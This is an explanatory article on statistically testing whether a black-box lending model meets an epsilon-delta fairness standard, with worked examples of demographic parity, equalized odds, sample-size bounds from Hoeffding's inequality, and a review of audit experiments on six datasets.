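# Testing whether a model is epsilon-fair from its predictions alone, and the privacy costs of the test

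## The client, the model owner and the fairness measures

A black-box fairness test checks whether a model treats groups of people alike when the tester cannot see inside the model. Suppose a lender decides on mortgage applications with a machine-learning model that runs on its own servers. Before sending customers to this lender, a broker wants to know whether the model treats young and older applicants alike. The broker can submit applications and see whether each is approved or refused, but it cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set by training), code or training data.

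The lender is the model owner, and the broker is the client, with black-box access to the model. A third party that tests on behalf of others is usually called an auditor, or a regulator if it has public authority. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, study almost exactly this case. An auditor submits credit profiles, sees only the decisions, and must determine whether approval rates differ between groups by more than a regulator allows. Some systems also return a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat testing with scores as a separate kind of test, because a gap in average scores is a different quantity from a gap in decisions. The owner may also tell the auditor a good deal about how the system works, but *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) relies only on the pairs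 of query and answer that the auditor has collected.

The lender wants to hide the weights because developing them took money, data and expertise, and a competitor who had them could offer the same service without the expense. Lenders can be very guarded about their models. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a US online lending platform that gave them the records of about 80,000 loans and every variable its underwriting model used. The platform withheld the model's risk score, so they had to train a stand-in model on the same variables.

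The broker also has data to keep secret, because testing the model requires records of real people, including their incomes, their debts and the group they belong to. *VerifyML* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) mentions loan records, disease histories and criminal records as examples of such test data. Secrecy also helps prevent cheating. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2021) points out that an owner who knows the test records beforehand can build a model that behaves well on those people and badly on everyone else.

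### Three measures of the fairness gap

Segal and colleagues use three measures of whether a model treats groups alike. Each measure uses a rate computed for every group, and the fairness gap is the largest difference in that rate between any two groups. In the notation used here, M(x) is the model's decision on an applicant with features x, and y is the true outcome, repaid or defaulted. An approval counts as a prediction that the applicant will repay, so M(x) ≠ y means that the prediction was wrong. P(… | a) is the share of members of group a for whom the condition "…" is true.

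Demographic parity compares approval rates:

max over groups a, b of |P(M(x) = approve | a) − P(M(x) = approve | b)|

Equalized odds compares error rates separately among people who repay and among people who default, and takes the worse of the two differences:

max over groups a, b and outcomes y of |P(M(x) ≠ y | a, y) − P(M(x) ≠ y | b, y)|

Overall risk equality compares error rates with both kinds of mistake thrown together:

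max over groups a, b of |P(M(x) ≠ y | a) − P(M(x) ≠ y | b)|

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, invent a bank with 8,000 mortgage applicants, and one version of its model sorts them like this:

| Group | Repaid, approved | Repaid, refused | Defaulted, approved | Defaulted, refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
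| Experienced workers | 1,400 | 600 | 400 | 3,600 | 6,000 |
| Young workers | 140 | 60 | 460 | 1,340 | 2,000 |

The model approves 1,800 of the 6,000 experienced workers and 600 of the 2,000 young ones. Both approval rates are 30%, so the demographic parity gap is zero.

Equalized odds compares the two groups' error rates separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted. Among those who repaid, the model wrongly refused 600 of 2,000 in the older group and 60 of 200 in the younger, again 30% each. Among those who defaulted, it wrongly approved 400 of 4,000 (10%) in the older group and 460 of 1,800 (25.6%) in the younger. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the two differences, 0.156.

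The gap for overall risk equality is 0.093, because the model is wrong about 1,000 of 6,000 experienced workers (16.7%) and 520 of 2,000 young ones (26%). A client who tolerates a gap of 0.05 would pass this model on demographic parity and fail it on the other two measures.

If the bank changes only how many defaulters it approves, to 1,200 of the experienced ones and 540 of the young ones (30% of each), the equalized odds gap drops to zero. The gap in overall error also drops to zero, since the model is now wrong about 30% of each group. But the approval rates are now 43.3% for experienced applicants and 34% for young ones, so demographic parity fails by 0.093.

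The trouble lies in the base rates, the shares of each group that really do repay: a third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the young ones. Bargh and colleagues show that when equalized odds holds exactly, the difference in approval rates equals

(p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR)

where p₀ and p₁ are the two base rates, TPR is the share of repayers that the model approves and FPR the share of defaulters that it approves. With the numbers above, that is (0.333 − 0.1) × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.093. The product is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the model approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, in which case it is no better than a lottery. Even the lottery does not satisfy everybody. If the bank approves 30% of every category, demographic parity and equalized odds both hold, but the model is wrong about 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young ones.

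Trained models show the same conflict. Segal and colleagues trained one to recognise gender in photographs of celebrities, split the people into a white group and a group of all others, and tested it with a tolerance of 0.05. It passed on overall risk equality (a gap of 0.007 on the test set) and equalized odds (0.017), but failed on demographic parity (0.083). The likely reason is that one gender makes up about 59% of the photographs in one group and 48% in the other, so even a perfect classifier would have a demographic parity gap of around 0.11. They then trained a second model on samples that deliberately included too few examples from the smallest part of the minority group. Its gaps on the two error measures rose to 0.034 and 0.045, but its demographic parity gap fell to 0.039, which makes it look fairer than the first model on that measure.

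Choosing a fairness measure is a legal and moral decision that no statistical argument settles. An unequal approval rate may be an injustice or may reflect a real difference in creditworthiness, so Coots and colleagues argue that approval rates alone are weak evidence of discrimination. They also found that the pricing of the lender they studied overestimated the risk of women and underestimated that of Black borrowers. Adding gender and race to the model would correct this, but US fair lending law forbids it. The measure is an input to the test, as are the tolerance ε and the accepted risk δ of passing a model whose unfairness exceeds ε.

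### Which measures need true outcomes

Testing for demographic parity requires only the decisions and each applicant's group. Testing for equalized odds or overall risk equality also requires data on who repaid, which is hard to get in lending because rejected applicants had no loan to repay. This is called the selective labels problem, and it can leave most applicants without a recorded outcome. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 files of LendingClub, a US online lender, which contain 53,367 issued loans and 337,277 rejected applications, so outcomes exist for about 14% of the applicants.

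For some measures, a test that uses only those 14% is worthless. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the gap in "equal opportunity" (the half of equalized odds that concerns repayers) is always zero among people whom the model approved, because every group's repayers in that sample have an approval rate of 100%. A broker with repayment records from another lender avoids this problem, but its records cover only the people whom that lender approved.

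Another option is to predict the missing outcomes, but this introduces a new error. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in the measured gap in overall accuracy is the difference between two products, each being one group's refusal rate times the predictor's average error among that group's refused applicants. The bank above refuses 70% of each group. If the predictor overstates repayment by ten percentage points among refused young workers and is right on average about the other refused applicants, the measured gap is off by 0.07, which is more than the tolerance of 0.05.

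Demographic parity is popular with auditors because it needs less data than the other two measures, and Bargh and colleagues note that many legal and professional frameworks adopt it for this reason. But a client who picks it only because it can't compute the others is making a moral choice based on convenience. Demographic parity also requires the group of every person in the test set, and US lenders may not collect that information. The platform in the audit by Coots and colleagues estimated race from surnames and places of residence, and gender from first names. Errors in such estimates affect all three measures.

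### Semi-honest and malicious parties

Whether a test result is valid also depends on how the two sides behave during the test. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) sets out the standard cryptographic terms for this behavior. A semi-honest party follows the protocol exactly but studies every message it receives to learn more than it should. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way.

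A semi-honest lender would answer the broker's queries with its real model but quietly keep the applications. A malicious lender could answer with a fairer model, or change individual answers once it has worked out which applicants are young. A semi-honest broker would send the agreed applications and then try to infer the model's weights from the replies. A malicious broker would choose its queries to make the weights easier to infer.

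Lindell and Pinkas list three things that even a protocol secure against malicious parties cannot prevent: a party may refuse to take part, break off early, or supply something other than its true input. In a fairness test the owner's input is the model, so a protocol can compute the gap correctly for a model that the lender has never used on a customer. Tying the tested model to the one in use requires a further device, such as a commitment, a short published value that binds the owner to one model without revealing it.

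Segal and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, assume that the owner is malicious and the client is semi-honest. Xu and colleagues justify the assumption about the client by saying that it needs a correct result because it will rely on the model afterwards. This is a good reason to expect the client to compute the result correctly, but a weaker reason to expect that it won't try to obtain the model's weights. A competitor who poses as a client falls outside these guarantees.

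Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, describe an intermediate type of party, one that will cheat if it expects to get away with it. A protocol against such a party only needs to expose any attempt to cheat with a fixed probability, say one half. The weakest form of this protection takes only about twice as much work as protection against semi-honest parties. They have in mind businesses with a reputation to lose, and a licensed lender seems to fit that description better than it fits either standard type.

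### How the problem arose

An early proposal, made by Michael Veale and Reuben Binns in 2017, was for a trusted third party to hold people's sensitive attributes so that models could be checked. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues objected in *Blind Justice* (2018) that people would then have to disclose their race or religion to another organisation, which might lose the data to hackers, and that the owner might have to hand over its model as well. They proposed instead that the owner and a regulator jointly compute whether the model is fair, with the sensitive attributes encrypted throughout and the model hidden from the regulator. A model that passes gets a certificate. Their fairness condition was a variant of demographic parity that uses the ratio of approval rates instead of the difference. The bank's second model above, with approval rates of 34% and 43.3%, would score 78%.

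Kilbertus and colleagues certified a model's behaviour on a particular set of people. They did not say how far that result applies to people outside the set, and most of their effort went into training fair models under encryption. Segal and colleagues, who posted their paper in September 2020 and published it in May 2021, left out the training and accepted any finished model. Their main addition was a statistical guarantee. Their formula gives the number of people from each group that the test set must contain before a small gap between groups in that set supports a claim about the whole population.

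Their design still placed a regulator between the client and the model owner, though they noted that the client could do the regulator's job itself. In 2022, Xu and colleagues built a system that works this way. The client runs the test on its own private records, and the owner learns nothing about them. Most of the new work went into speeding up the cryptography that protects against a malicious owner enough to be practical.

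Later systems have moved toward having the owner prove that its model is fair. In *FairZK* (2025), the owner commits to a model and gives the client a zero-knowledge proof of its fairness, which reveals nothing else about the weights. Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) return to the case of the lender and the broker in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*. They observe that the confidentiality that lets companies offer such services lawfully also makes the services hard for outsiders to check. They criticise earlier certificates for covering only a fixed dataset, when both the applicants and the owner's conduct can change after the test.

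## What "epsilon-fair with confidence 1 minus delta" means

Segal and colleagues call a model ε-fair if its fairness gap is smaller than ε with confidence 1 − δ. As a formula:

Pr[fairness gap > ε] ≤ δ

Xu and colleagues use the same formula. The gap in it is the model's true gap over the whole population, which isn't random. The first version of the bank's model above has an equalized odds gap of 0.156. With ε = 0.05, the probability that its gap exceeds ε is 1, and for a model with a gap of 0.01 it is 0. Taken literally, the formula gives the same answer for δ = 0.001 as for δ = 0.9, so δ has no effect.

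Chance enters when the client draws the test set. Another draw would contain other applicants, show another empirical gap and perhaps lead to another verdict. So δ has to describe the test, and the exact reading of the definition is this:

Whatever model the owner submits, if its fairness gap exceeds ε, the test certifies it with probability at most δ.

The proof by Segal and colleagues fits this reading. They show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the rates in the test set are so close to the true rates that no model with a gap above ε can pass. The model stays fixed while the test set varies. The guarantee holds even if the model's owner wants to cheat, as long as the owner can't see the test set before fixing the model. They call the definition "PAC-style", after the "probably approximately correct" standard in learning theory, which requires a result to be roughly right for most random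 draws of the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which treats audits as hypothesis tests, also defines an audit's error rates over the randomness in the evidence.

### What delta says about one certified model

The chance that a certified model is fair depends partly on what share of the tested models are fair, so a certificate with δ = 0.05 doesn't make that chance 95%. Suppose clients test 1,000 models, and the test certifies 5% of those that exceed the tolerance and 80% of those that don't. If 900 models exceed the tolerance, the test certifies 45 of them and 80 of the 100 fair ones, so 36% of the certified models are unfair. If only 100 exceed it, the same test certifies 5 unfair models and 720 fair ones, so 0.7% of the certified models are unfair.

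To get the probability that a particular model is fair, the client has to add an assumption about how common unfair models are. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) does this for small groups, with a Bayesian test that returns a probability given the data. Suppose a client sees 10 approvals among 20 people in one group and 6 among 20 in the other. If it assumed beforehand that each group's approval rate was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, the probability that the two rates were within 0.05 of each other was about one in ten before the test and is about one in eight after it. A different starting assumption would change these probabilities, and a lender and a broker with opposite interests will probably not agree on one. That is a good reason to use δ, which doesn't require such an assumption.

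δ limits a long-run error rate. Lakens (2017) writes in *Equivalence Tests* that people who act on tests of this kind will not, in the long run, be wrong more often than the error rate they chose. For fairness tests, the count above shows this must mean that at most a share δ of the tests of unfair models are wrong. δ doesn't limit the share of certificates that are wrong.

### The burden of proof

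A hypothesis test starts from a claim, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the data provide strong evidence against it. In the definition above, the null hypothesis is that the gap exceeds ε, so the test starts by assuming the model is unfair. Certifying the model means rejecting that hypothesis, and δ is the maximum probability of rejecting it when it is true.

The more familiar test starts from the opposite end. Its null hypothesis is that the groups do not differ at all, and a model passes unless the data prove a difference. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, call someone who presumes fairness an optimist and someone who presumes unfairness a pessimist. (They apply the two presumptions to a minimum accuracy that every group must reach, but the logic carries over to gaps.)

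The choice affects what the owner will do. Under a presumption of fairness, a small test set makes a pass more likely, so the owner has no reason to help the auditor get data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes this complaint about New York City's law on hiring software, which requires bias audits without saying which hypothesis they should start from. If the audit instead presumes unfairness, an owner who wants a certificate must make sure there is enough evidence.

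Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this perverse incentive in 18 standard datasets and mostly didn't find it, since the optimist's score tended to rise as they added data. But they retrained the models each time, and more data made the models better. An owner with a finished model can still gain by keeping the test small.

Statisticians call the pessimist's approach equivalence testing. It comes from drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to show that a new version of a drug works like the old one. According to *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026), regulators require a 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two drugs to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one of the claim that the difference is above the upper limit and one of the claim that it is below the lower limit. The drugs count as equivalent only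 if the tests reject both claims. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) uses the same procedure to audit insurance prices because it puts the burden of proof on the firm.

Researchers often confuse the two approaches. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had failed to find a difference.

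### Approval rates of 50% and 30%, with 20 people per group

Suppose a lender approves 50% of older applicants and 30% of young ones. The demographic parity gap is 0.20, four times a tolerance of 0.05. A broker tests the model on 20 people from each group.

The number of approvals in each group then follows a binomial distribution with 20 trials, with probability 0.5 for the older applicants and 0.3 for the young ones. The empirical gap is 0.05 or less exactly when the two numbers differ by at most one. The probabilities of all such pairs add up to 16.8%, so this model appears to meet the tolerance about one time in six.

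The optimist's test, a standard test for a difference between two proportions at the 5% level, does much worse. It finds no significant difference in 75.5% of all possible draws, and in those cases the broker would report no evidence of unequal treatment. That report would be literally correct, and the lender could publish it.

The drawback of an equivalence test is that it can't certify a model that is fair from a sample of only 20 people per group. Even if the model approved 8 of 20 people in both groups, a 90% interval for the true difference would run from about −0.25 to 0.25, far outside the tolerance on both sides.

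### When the empirical gap replaces the true one

After giving the definition, Xu and colleagues remark that in practice one usually replaces the fairness gap in the formula with the empirical gap. This is convenient because nobody can observe the true gap. Once the client has the predictions, the empirical gap is a known number, and the test only checks whether it is below ε. That check ignores the difference between the test set and the population, which δ was meant to account for.

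In the example above, a client who follows the remark passes a model with a gap of 0.20 one time in six. A larger test set helps catch a model with a gap that large, but not one whose gap is only slightly above the threshold. If two groups have a true gap of 0.051, the empirical gap in a large test set falls below 0.051 about as often as above it, so the client passes the model nearly half the time. The real δ of this shortcut is therefore close to 0.5, regardless of the δ written on the certificate.

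This problem is easy to fix without changing the cryptography, because in the system of Xu and colleagues the client receives the predictions and does the final calculation itself. The client can require the empirical gap to be below ε by a margin that depends on the size of the test set, as Segal and colleagues do.

### Certified, shown unfair, undecided

A model that fails to get a certificate may still be fair. To show that it is unfair, the client needs a second test, whose null hypothesis is that the gap is within ε. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) develop such a test for cases where a false accusation would do serious harm. In large samples, the probability of a false accusation is highest when the disparity equals the tolerance, where it matches the chosen error level, and it falls towards zero for any smaller disparity. They also offer more sensitive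 tests for early warnings, which miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms.

With both tests, there are three possible outcomes, which Huang and Hooker call pass, fail and insufficient information. They use a confidence interval to decide which applies. A model passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, fails if the whole interval lies outside it, and is otherwise undecided. The table applies their rule to invented results, with ε = 0.05 and a 5% error level, which corresponds to a 90% interval. The last column gives the result of the ordinary 5% test of "no difference".

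| People per group | Approval rates in the test set | 90% interval for the true difference | Outcome | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% and 30% | −0.049 to 0.449 | undecided | no |
| 2,000 | 31% and 30% | −0.014 to 0.034 | certified | no |
| 2,000 | 34% and 30% | 0.016 to 0.064 | undecided | yes |
| 2,000 | 40% and 30% | 0.075 to 0.125 | shown unfair | yes |
| 100,000 | 31% and 30% | 0.007 to 0.013 | certified | yes |

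The last column is nearly useless for deciding whether to certify. Its entry is "no" for a tiny sample that is consistent with almost any gap, and "yes" for a gap of one percentage point, which the client has already declared acceptable.

Segal and colleagues report only two outcomes. At a tolerance of 0.05 in overall error, they list a model with an empirical gap of 0.450 as "Failed". They also list a model with a gap of 0.012 as "Failed", because its test set was too small, and only a dagger distinguishes this result from the other. A broker who saw only the word "Failed" would drop both lenders, though the one with the smaller gap may well be fair.

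Huang and Hooker insist that an undecided result is not a pass and should lead to more data or to a further step agreed beforehand. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses the term "no-power zone" for cases where a group is too small for the data to overturn a presumption of fairness. In such cases, an auditor would report "no violation found" even if the model were unfair.

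A client can also resolve an undecided result by raising ε. Segal and colleagues mention that one of their face datasets, with only 559 images in the smaller group and an empirical gap of 0.049, would get its certificate at ε = 0.2. This is statistically sound because their method in effect computes an upper limit for the gap, and if the gap is below that limit, it is also below any larger ε the client picks. But ε is supposed to be the amount of inequality that is acceptable, and a value chosen so that the model passes reflects only how little data there was. Huang and Hooker want the margins fixed before anyone looks at the data.

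### Other meanings of epsilon and delta

Papers on fairness and privacy use the same two letters for quite different things, often within a few pages of each other.

Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset by limiting how much one person's record can affect what an algorithm publishes, and ε_DP sets that limit. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε_DP. An ε_DP of 1 is common and counts as fairly strong protection, but every model would meet a fairness tolerance of 1, because two rates can't differ by more than 1.

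Some fairness definitions also use this exponential form. Himmelreich and colleagues describe one that requires the ratio of two groups' rates to lie between e^−ε and e^ε. Approval rates of 2% and 1% differ by only 0.01, which meets a tolerance of 0.05 in the sense used here, but their ratio is 2, which would need an ε of about 0.69. Legal rules that use ratios can likewise reject rates whose difference is small.

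Individual fairness compares people instead of groups, and requires a model to treat similar people similarly. A model can satisfy group fairness without satisfying individual fairness. For example, a lottery that approves 30% of every group has a demographic parity gap of zero, yet it may approve one of two identical applicants and refuse the other. In one common version of individual fairness, ε sets how close two applicants must be to count as similar, and δ sets how far apart their results may then be, so neither is a probability. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) instead uses δ for the tolerance and ε for a step size in the search for similar people whom the model treats worse. In Zhou, Vossler and colleagues' *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), ε is the smallest share of the population that counts as a subgroup.

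| Where | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| The fairness test described here | largest tolerated gap between groups | largest accepted probability of certifying a model with a bigger gap |
| Differential privacy | limit on one person's influence on the output | small allowance for breaking that limit |
| Individual fairness, common version | how close two people must be to count as similar | how far their results may differ |
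| Molina and Loiseau's "probable" fairness, as reported by Himmelreich and colleagues | largest tolerated discrimination | share of people who may suffer more than that |

The last row is the easiest to confuse with the first. In the last row, a δ of 0.05 permits serious discrimination against one person in twenty, while in the test described here it is a probability of error that doesn't fall on any particular person.

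### Subgroups and populations outside the definition

The definition covers only the groups that the client listed. Suppose a lender's applicants are split equally among young women, young men, older women and older men. The lender approves 20% of the young women and older men, and 40% of the young men and older women. Its approval rate is then 30% for young applicants, older applicants, women and men. Tests by age and by gender would each find a gap of zero, even though the gap between young women and young men is 0.20.

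Listing every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 subgroups from three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, and they leave out age. Most of these groups would have very few people in any test set. One proposed remedy multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so that small groups need less data. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people it should protect. With ε = 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, since the model could be wrong about every member and still pass.

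The auditor can also search for badly treated subgroups as the test goes on. Zhou and colleagues show that finding a subgroup on which the model performs below a set threshold proves there is a problem. If the search finds none, such subgroups may still exist, unless the auditor's strategy is good enough to find every one eventually. Zhou and colleagues warn against general claims of robustness after a weak search.

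The definition also applies to only one population. Segal and colleagues write "ε-fair on (G, D)", where G is the list of groups and D is the distribution from which the test set comes, but certificates often omit the part in brackets. The bank's second model had a demographic parity gap of 0.093 in a population where 10% of the young workers repaid. In a city where 30% of them repay and nothing else differs, the same model has a gap of 0.013. At a tolerance of 0.05, the model is unfair in the first population and fair in the second, so a broker whose test records come from one can't be certain whether the model is fair in the other.

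## The hypothesis test and the number of predictions it needs

Once the client has settled the groups, the population, ε and δ, it has to decide how far below ε the empirical gap must lie. The answer depends on how many people are in the test set. Segal and colleagues cover both in one rule, which they call Claim 1. The client certifies the model if the empirical gap is below ε and every group in the test set has at least this many members:

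2 / (ε − empirical gap)² × ln(2|G||Y| / δ)

Here |G| is the number of groups, |Y| is the number of labels the model can give (two, if the only labels are "approve" and "refuse"), and ln is the natural logarithm.

### Where the formula comes from

In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for a sum S of variables that each lie between a lower limit aᵢ and an upper limit bᵢ:

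P(|S − E[S]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²)

A group's error rate in the test set is a sum of this kind. Each of its m members adds 1/m if the model is wrong about them and 0 otherwise, so Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)² is m × (1/m)², or 1/m. This gives

P(|empirical rate − true rate| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²)

With 3,506 people, for example, the chance of being off by 0.025 or more is at most 2.5%, for any true error rate and any m.

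The client needs every group's rate to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is the union bound. So the chance that some group's rate is off by t or more is at most 2|G| exp(−2mt²), where m is the size of the smallest group. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

t = √( ln(2|G|/δ) / (2m) )

The last step is the triangle inequality. If no rate is off by more than t, no difference between two rates is off by more than 2t, since at worst one rate is t too high and the other t too low. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true gap is at most the empirical gap plus 2t, and the client can certify the model if

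empirical gap + 2t ≤ ε

Solving this for m gives Claim 1 without |Y|. In the proof by Segal and colleagues, |Y| only makes the bound on the chance of error smaller than δ, and a test of overall error rates doesn't need it. Neither does a test of demographic parity with two labels, because a group's refusal rate is one minus its approval rate. A test of equalized odds does use |Y|, because each combination of group and true outcome has its own rate. In that test, m is the number of people in the smallest combination.

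In the first form, the required sample size depends on a gap that the client measures on that same sample. This is a concern because the published proof sets t to half the difference between ε and the empirical gap, but Hoeffding's inequality requires a t that doesn't depend on the data. The second form also avoids this, because its t depends only on m, |G| and δ, which the client knows before it sees any predictions.

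The client still has to fix m in advance. If it keeps adding people until the model passes, each new look at the data is another chance of a wrong certificate. A simple remedy is to divide δ by the number of looks the client plans.

### What makes the number large

The table applies the rule to error rates, leaving out |Y|.

| Groups | ε | δ | Empirical gap | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
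| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 3,506 | 7,012 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5,478 | 10,956 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 87,641 | 175,282 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 877 | 1,754 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0 | 14,023 | 28,046 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0 | 6,636 | 13,272 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 4,794 | 47,940 |
| 2,592 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 9,240 | about 24 million |

The margin has the largest effect on the size of the test set, because the formula squares it. Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed, and no test on randomly drawn people can avoid this in general. When epsilon is 0.05, an empirical gap of 0.04 leaves a margin of only 0.01, so the test needs 25 times as many people as it would with a gap of zero.

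Higher confidence requires comparatively few extra predictions because δ is inside a logarithm. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 less than doubles the sample, so a client that can get enough predictions to run the test at all might as well choose a small δ.

The number of groups is inside the same logarithm, so the number of predictions needed per group grows slowly as groups are added. The total grows faster because every group needs its own members. The last row uses the 2,592 subgroups that Himmelreich and colleagues counted.

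When a group is rare, the client has to find more people but doesn't need more predictions, as long as it learns each person's group before querying the model. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a client drawing people at random needs about 175,000 of them to expect 3,506 members of that group, and about 180,000 to be 95% sure of getting that many. It can then query the model on only those 3,506 and an equal number of others.

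Testing for equalized odds can require a much longer search. In the invented bank of Bargh and colleagues, a quarter of the applicants are young workers, and only a tenth of those repay. With two groups and two outcomes, the rule requires 4,061 people in each of the four combinations, even if the empirical gap is zero. Young workers who repay are 2.5% of all applicants, so the client would need about 162,000 random applicants to find that many. Testing overall error rates would take about 14,000 applicants. The client can't pick out the repayers in advance because it learns who repaid only after the loans have run.

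Segal and colleagues give an example with 100 groups, an empirical gap of 0.05, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, which means the test may be wrong one time in five. They calculate that it needs about 6,800 people per group, but they use ln(2|G|/δ²), which isn't the logarithm in Claim 1. Claim 1 gives 6,081 with two labels, and 5,527 without the label factor, so their error is on the safe side and changes little. Their comment that 6,800 is not too far from existing training set sizes is more misleading, because 6,800 is the number per group. The test needs 680,000 people for all 100 groups, nearly four times the number of photographs in the largest dataset they tested.

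### How often a fair model fails

Claim 1 limits the error of certifying an unfair model (false certification), but not that of refusing to certify a fair one (false refusal).

In the protocol of Segal and colleagues, the regulator first calculates the minimum size of the test set by assuming an empirical gap of zero, and aborts if the test set is smaller. This assumption is harmless as a first check, but it is a bad basis for choosing how many people to test. Suppose a lender's model approves exactly 30% of each group, so that the true gap is zero, and the test set has 3,506 people per group. At that size, the model passes only if both groups have the same number of approvals, which happens in about 1% of draws.

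To make false refusal rare, the client has to leave room for chance differences in the test set. Hoeffding's inequality gives one answer that works for any approval rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical gap is no more than 2t above the true gap. The test adds another 2t, so the model passes if its true gap plus 4t is at most ε. That takes four times the sample of Claim 1, with the true gap in place of the empirical one. For two groups and a true gap of zero, the number per group is

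8/ε² × ln(4/δ)

or 14,023 when ε and δ are both 0.05. The same expression appears in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), on black-box tests of large language models. There it is the baseline for measuring a gap in AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

For a lender that approves 30% of each group, 14,023 is more than necessary. Based on the actual spread of the approval counts, about 6,500 people per group are enough for the model to pass 90% of the time.

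At that size the test is also far stricter than δ suggests. If the lender approved 30% of one group and 35% of the other, which is right at the tolerance, its chance of passing would be about four in a million, while the client asked for at most 5%. The test is this strict because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible rate, the union bound adds the probabilities of events that can overlap, and the triangle inequality allows for both estimated rates being wrong in the worst direction at once. Each step is safe, but together they make the test often refuse to certify a fair model.

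To show that a model is unfair, the client reverses this reasoning and checks whether the empirical gap minus 2t exceeds ε. Tang and colleagues compute a similar lower limit on the disparity with a different method, which takes the shape of the data into account. From their limit, the auditor gets the minimum size of the disparity as well as a verdict.

### The experiments on six datasets

Segal and colleagues tried the rule on six datasets, with δ = 0.05 and tolerances of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. They trained an ordinary model on each dataset and tested it on records it had not seen. UTKFace, LFW and CelebA contain photographs of faces, from which the model predicts gender. Colored-MNIST contains handwritten digits, half of them colored red, and the model predicts whether a digit is below five. Adult Income is a table of personal data for predicting high or low income, and TIMIT contains recordings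 of speakers with different dialects.

The table shows the results for overall error rates. The fourth column gives the number of people or items that Claim 1 requires in the smaller group at ε = 0.05, without the label factor.

| Dataset | Groups | Empirical gap | Needed at ε = 0.05 | Smallest ε at which it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | red and white digits | 0.001 | 3,651 | 0.05 |
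| CelebA | white people and all others | 0.007 | 4,740 | 0.05 |
| UTKFace | Black and white people | 0.012 | 6,070 | 0.075 |
| TIMIT | two sets of dialects | 0.040 | 87,641 | none |
| LFW | Black people and all others | 0.049 | about 8.8 million | none |
| Adult Income | men and women | 0.108 | no number is enough | none |

Adult Income was the only dataset that failed because of a large gap. It has records of about 16,200 women. If half of them were in the test set, the true gap is at least 0.075, so the model is unfair at a tolerance of 0.05. TIMIT and LFW had measured gaps below 0.05, but far too little data to show that their true gaps were also below 0.05.

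The model failed on UTKFace at ε = 0.05 because the test set was too small for the rule. Half of the dataset's 14,604 photographs went into the test set, and 31% show Black people, so the smaller group had about 2,263 test photographs. The rule requires 6,070 at ε = 0.05 but only 2,209 at ε = 0.075, where the model just passed. With the label factor, the requirement at 0.075 would be 2,558 and the model would fail, so Segal and colleagues seem to have left the factor out of their tests of error rates.

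Segal and colleagues note that equalized odds needs at least twice as much data, because it splits each group by true outcome. Only CelebA had enough to pass on that measure at 0.05. Colored-MNIST, which did well on overall error, had an equalized odds gap of 0.022. At that gap the rule requires 12,947 digits in each of the four combinations of color and label, and each combination has only 17,500 before any are set aside for training. They conclude that the amount of data should influence the choice of fairness measure, which again makes a moral choice depend on convenience.

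CelebA's certificate is weaker than it looks, because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent draws and the dataset's 177,683 photographs show only about 8,500 people, or roughly 21 pictures of each. A model that gets someone's gender wrong in one picture is likely to get it wrong in another. The smaller group has 17% of the photographs, which suggests about 1,400 different people. If each person should count only once, that is far short of the required 4,740. The effective sample size is probably between the number of people and the number of photographs, depending on how often the model repeats its mistakes on the same person.

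The CelebA model that Segal and colleagues trained on skewed samples failed the test at a tolerance of 0.05, with a gap of 0.034 in overall error. This failure doesn't show that the model is biased. At that gap the rule requires 34,235 photographs in the smaller group, and the whole dataset has only about 30,000, so the model could not have passed. The gap is within the tolerance, so the model is quite possibly fair by the definition in use.

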